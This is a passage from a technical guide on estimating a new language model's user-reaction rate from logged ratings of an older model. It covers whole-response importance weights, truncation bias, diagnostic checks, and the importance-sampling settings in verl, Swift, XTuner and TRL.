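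The table compares this with the quadratic error bound for token-level weights, $2T(T-1)\varepsilon^2$, which Li and colleagues start from in *Trust Region Masking*. If every token is an even two-way choice under μ, the total variation distance $\varepsilon$ is $\tfrac12\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The standard errors are for self-normalised whole-response weights that are unrelated to the ratings.

| Per-token χ² | Effective sample size | Standard error of the estimated rate | Error bound for token-level weights |
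|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 8,600 | 0.3 percentage points | 22 |
| 0.005 | 2,240 | 0.6 percentage points | 224 |
| 0.02 | 26 | 5.9 percentage points | 897 |

Since no rating exceeds 1, a bound of 22 gives no assurance, even in the mildest case. The $T^{3/2}$ bound is tighter, but at 1.7 it is still above the maximum rating.

The example's own assumptions allow a more informative calculation. The first-order weight, which corresponds to token-level training, omits the products of two or more deviations. These terms have a mean square of $(1+\chi^2)^T-1-T\chi^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bias is at most their root mean square times the standard deviation of the ratings. At $\chi^2=0.0005$, this bound is 3.3 percentage points, or ten times the standard error with the exact weight. The exact weight reduces precision only slightly here, so the developer should use it for evaluation.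 In training, the two gradients should also be similar at this distance, and comparing them takes little compute.

At $\chi^2=0.005$, the exact weight is still usable if the assumptions hold. Real text may have more extreme weights, so truncation is a sensible precaution, provided that the developer reports its bias. Because the weights average to 1 and ratings lie between 0 and 1, the average truncated estimate $J_C$ gives limits on the true value:

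$$J_C\;\le\;J(\pi)\;\le\;J_C+\big(1-\mathbb{E}_\mu[\min(w,C)]\big).$$

The term in brackets is the total weight that the cap removes. Approximating the log weights as normal gives these figures for the plain, unnormalised estimate:

| Cap | Average capped weight | Average estimate (true rate 10%) | Standard error, in points | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 7.2% | 0.30 | 35% |
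| 10 | 0.96 | 9.6% | 0.53 | 13.5% |
| 50 | 0.999 | 10.0% | 0.64 | 10.1% |
| None | 1 | 10.0% | 0.66 | None needed |

A cap of 2, the usual default in training libraries, is a poor choice for evaluating this log. Dividing by the sum of the capped weights would bring the 7.2% back to 10%, but only because ratings and weights are unrelated in this example.

At $\chi^2=0.02$, truncation does not help. Even a cap of 10 removes 46% of the weight, so the limits run from 5% to 51%. Reweighting tokens individually does not help either, because their effect on the estimate is biased by an unknown amount. The developer has three better options:

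- Move the target closer to μ. A model whose token probabilities lie halfway between μ's and π's has a quarter of the divergence, $\chi^2=0.005$, which raises the effective sample size from 26 to 2,240. The estimate then describes that intermediate model, which the developer would have to be willing to deploy.
- Fit a value model and average its predictions over fresh responses from π, leaving out the doubly robust correction, which would bring back the noise.
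- Collect fresh ratings. About 26 of them would be as informative as the whole log, and 1,000 would give a standard error of about one percentage point.

*Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) instead recommends truncated or masked whole-response weights for old data, and calls the truncated version optimal for ordinary short chats. That advice suits the middle case, but not the case where $\chi^2=0.02$. The guide also describes truncated whole-response weights as unbiased, but whole-response weights are unbiased only before truncation.

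Constant divergence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose π is identical to μ on 90% of prompts and has $\chi^2=0.05$ on the rest, perhaps because the developer retrained it on coding questions. The average is still 0.005, but the formula gives an effective sample size below 1 instead of 2,240. The developer should therefore repeat the calculation separately for different kinds of prompt. If the effective sample size is too small for only one kind, the developer can still use the log to evaluate π on the others.

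### Checks and the failures they reveal

| Check | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|
| Average whole-response weight, compared with 1 | Wrong denominators, omitted tokens, a filtered log, or responses that μ never writes |
| Effective sample size | Too few responses determine the estimate |
| Largest weight's share of the total | A single rating can change the result |
| Share of responses above the cap, by length | The cap removes more influence at some lengths than at others |
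| Per-token KL divergence | Large drift or engine mismatch, and the positions where it occurs |
| Small fresh sample from π | Common π responses that are missing from the log, or changes in how users rate |

The average weight should lie within two or three standard errors of 1. In the worked case, the standard error is 0.004, 0.019 or 0.19 for the smallest, middle and largest divergence between the models, so the check is very sensitive when the models are close. If a recording error raises the average token ratio from 1 to 1.001, the average whole-response weight at 300 tokens rises to about 1.35. Weights average to 1 for every prompt, so the check also works on groups of prompts, such as all coding questions. It does not work exactly on groups of responses of similar length, because the two models may differ in how often they write long answers.

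If the user with the largest weight had given the opposite 0-or-1 rating, the self-normalised estimate would change by that weight's share of the total. In the worked case, the largest of the 10,000 weights would typically make up about 0.04%, 0.5% and 4% of the total.

Counting the responses above the cap can understate the effect of truncation. With $\chi^2=0.005$ and a cap of 10, only 1.6% of 1,000-token responses exceed the cap, but truncation removes 38% of the total weight of all responses of that length. It removes 4% at 300 tokens and almost nothing at 100. The removed weight is therefore worth recording for each length, along with the count.

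Training libraries report per-token KL as the average of either $-\log\rho_t$, which can be negative in a sample, or $\rho_t-1-\log\rho_t$, which is never negative. The second minus the first is the average token ratio minus 1, which should be close to zero. A persistent gap is a sign of incorrect denominators, so both averages are worth checking.

The warning levels in a training guide may be far too lenient for evaluating a policy from logs. The example code in *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) warns of a problem if the average weight is below 0.5 or above 2, the effective sample size is below 30%, the per-token KL exceeds 0.1, or the token-level χ² exceeds 1. At a token-level $\chi^2$ of 0.02, the per-token KL is only about 0.01, so neither divergence warning appears. The effective sample size would be 98% for the token ratios but is 0.26% for the whole-response weights, and an evaluator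 needs the whole-response figure.

### Why an average near 1 can mislead

Suppose π formats 3% of its replies as tables and μ formats one in 100,000 that way. A table then has an average weight of 3,000, while other replies average 0.97. A log of 10,000 replies has a 90% chance of containing no tables. If the other weights vary as they do at $\chi^2=0.005$, an average of 0.97 is within two standard errors of 1. The effective sample size and the largest weight's share also look normal.

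If users react to 60% of tables and 10% of other replies, π's true rate is 11.5%. A log with no tables gives an estimate of about 10%, with an apparent standard error of 0.6 percentage points. If one table appears, it adds 0.3 to the average weight and dominates the estimate. More checks on the same log cannot reliably solve this problem, because the responses that matter are missing from it.

Fresh responses from π can reveal the problem without any new ratings. About six in 200 would be tables, and scoring those tables with the old model would give weights in the thousands, while the largest weight in the log is about 45. Rating fresh responses is a weaker test for this failure, because even 1,000 ratings have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, too large to distinguish 11.5% from 10% with confidence. But fresh ratings can reveal changes that token probabilities would not show,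 such as users reacting less often because the new model is slower.

If an older model version also has ratings, the developer can back-test the weighting by using the newer version's log to estimate the older version's reaction rate, then comparing the estimate with the recorded rate. If the two differ, the weights, the log or the assumption of stable users is wrong. Agreement is encouraging if π is about as far from μ as the older version was.

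### Settings in training libraries

The libraries' settings are mainly for correcting engine mismatch and staleness in training. For evaluation, the developer can sum each response's log-ratios, exponentiate the sum and take the weighted average directly. For training, the setting names can be misleading because "sequence" does not always mean the whole-response weight.

Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch* uses "sequence-level" for the length-normalised ratio, while the libraries verl and XTuner use the full product. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, describes a single sequence-level ratio applied to all tokens, so a user should check the code for the formula.

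| Library | Setting for the weight | "Sequence" | Truncate or mask | Documented defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | `rollout_is`: `token`, `sequence` or null | Full product | One number truncates; a range such as `"0.5_5.0"` masks | Cap of 2.0 |
| Swift | `rollout_importance_sampling_mode` | Length-normalised ratio | `token_truncate`, `token_mask`, `sequence_truncate`, `sequence_mask` | No correction; threshold of 2 once enabled |
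| XTuner | `rollout_is_level`: `token`, `sequence` or `geometric` | Full product | `rollout_is_mode`: `truncate`, `mask` or `both` | Token and truncate, but no correction until the user sets a threshold |
| TRL | `vllm_importance_sampling_mode` | Check the code | Same four names as Swift | Correction on; cap of 2.0 |

The TRL defaults come from the code change that added the masking options, and later versions may differ. Names also change within a library. One example in verl's guide still sets the separate rejection option `rollout_rs` to `sequence`, which isn't in the guide's list of accepted values. The closest listed value is `seq_sum_k1`, which tests the full product, while `seq_mean_k1` tests the geometric mean.

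In verl, the loss function determines whether the weight has any effect. The setting `calculate_log_probs` must be true so that the inference engine records its probabilities. With `bypass_mode: true` and the default PPO loss, verl only logs the chosen weight, because PPO's token ratio already includes the difference from μ. Multiplying the gradient by the current model's whole-response weight requires `rollout_is: sequence` and `loss_type: reinforce`. With `bypass_mode: false`, the whole-response weight corrects only for the difference between μ and the model at the start of the batch, and PPO's token ratios correct for the updates after that.

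XTuner's `truncate` mode also raises weights below the lower threshold, so it is clipping in the sense used here. XTuner calculates the effective sample size after clipping, so with thresholds of 0.5 and 2, that figure can never fall below 64%, however extreme the unclipped weights are. The code requires the upper threshold before the lower one, and it rejects the example in XTuner's documentation, which reverses them.

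Swift and TRL also have a separate setting, `importance_sampling_level`, which chooses between GRPO and GSPO. Swift's *Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO)* shows that setting it to `sequence` also averages the log-ratios over tokens, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the same value for reproducing GSPO. Neither library's GSPO option gives the whole-response weight.

### Common errors

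Weighting by the average token ratio is an easy mistake to miss because the estimate looks stable. In the worked case with $\chi^2=0.02$, the average token ratio of a 300-token response has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{0.02/300}\approx0.008$. If μ's reaction rate is 10%, this weighting can move the estimate by at most 0.24 percentage points, even if π's true rate is 5% or 20%. The length-normalised ratio has nearly the same defect. A tiny standard error together with an estimate close to the old model's rate is a reason to check which ratio the program used.

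Another mistake is to put the reference model's probabilities in the denominator, often because the training program already has them. In the two-token example, suppose the reference model writes "a" 65% of the time. Dividing by its probabilities gives "aa" a weight of 1.51 instead of 2.56, and the estimate is 0.38 instead of 0.64. The average weight is 0.81 instead of 1, so a large log would reveal the error. Self-normalising raises the estimate only to 0.47 and hides the error, because normalised weights always average 1. The developer should therefore check the average before normalising.

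A program can also switch denominators when data are missing. Swift's rule for dropping stale responses uses the recorded sampling probabilities if they are available, and otherwise uses the training program's probabilities for the old policy. These substitutes may be close enough for a recent batch, but a developer working with an old log should check which probabilities Swift used.

Stable training doesn't show that training is unbiased. In the variant of the two-token example where the surrogate objective leads to the wrong policy, training would look smooth and successful. With a fixed log, the training program never samples from the new policy, so you can't tell from its reward curve whether the policy is the right one.

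A short stable run is weak evidence even that training will stay stable. Hu and colleagues' token-masked run learned well before it collapsed, and one of their runs without a response mask stopped improving only after about 4,000 updates. A developer training on old ratings should set aside part of the log for a whole-response estimate of the final model, and stop training while the estimate's effective sample size is still adequate. If the effective sample size has already fallen too low, the developer needs new ratings to tell whether the model improved.
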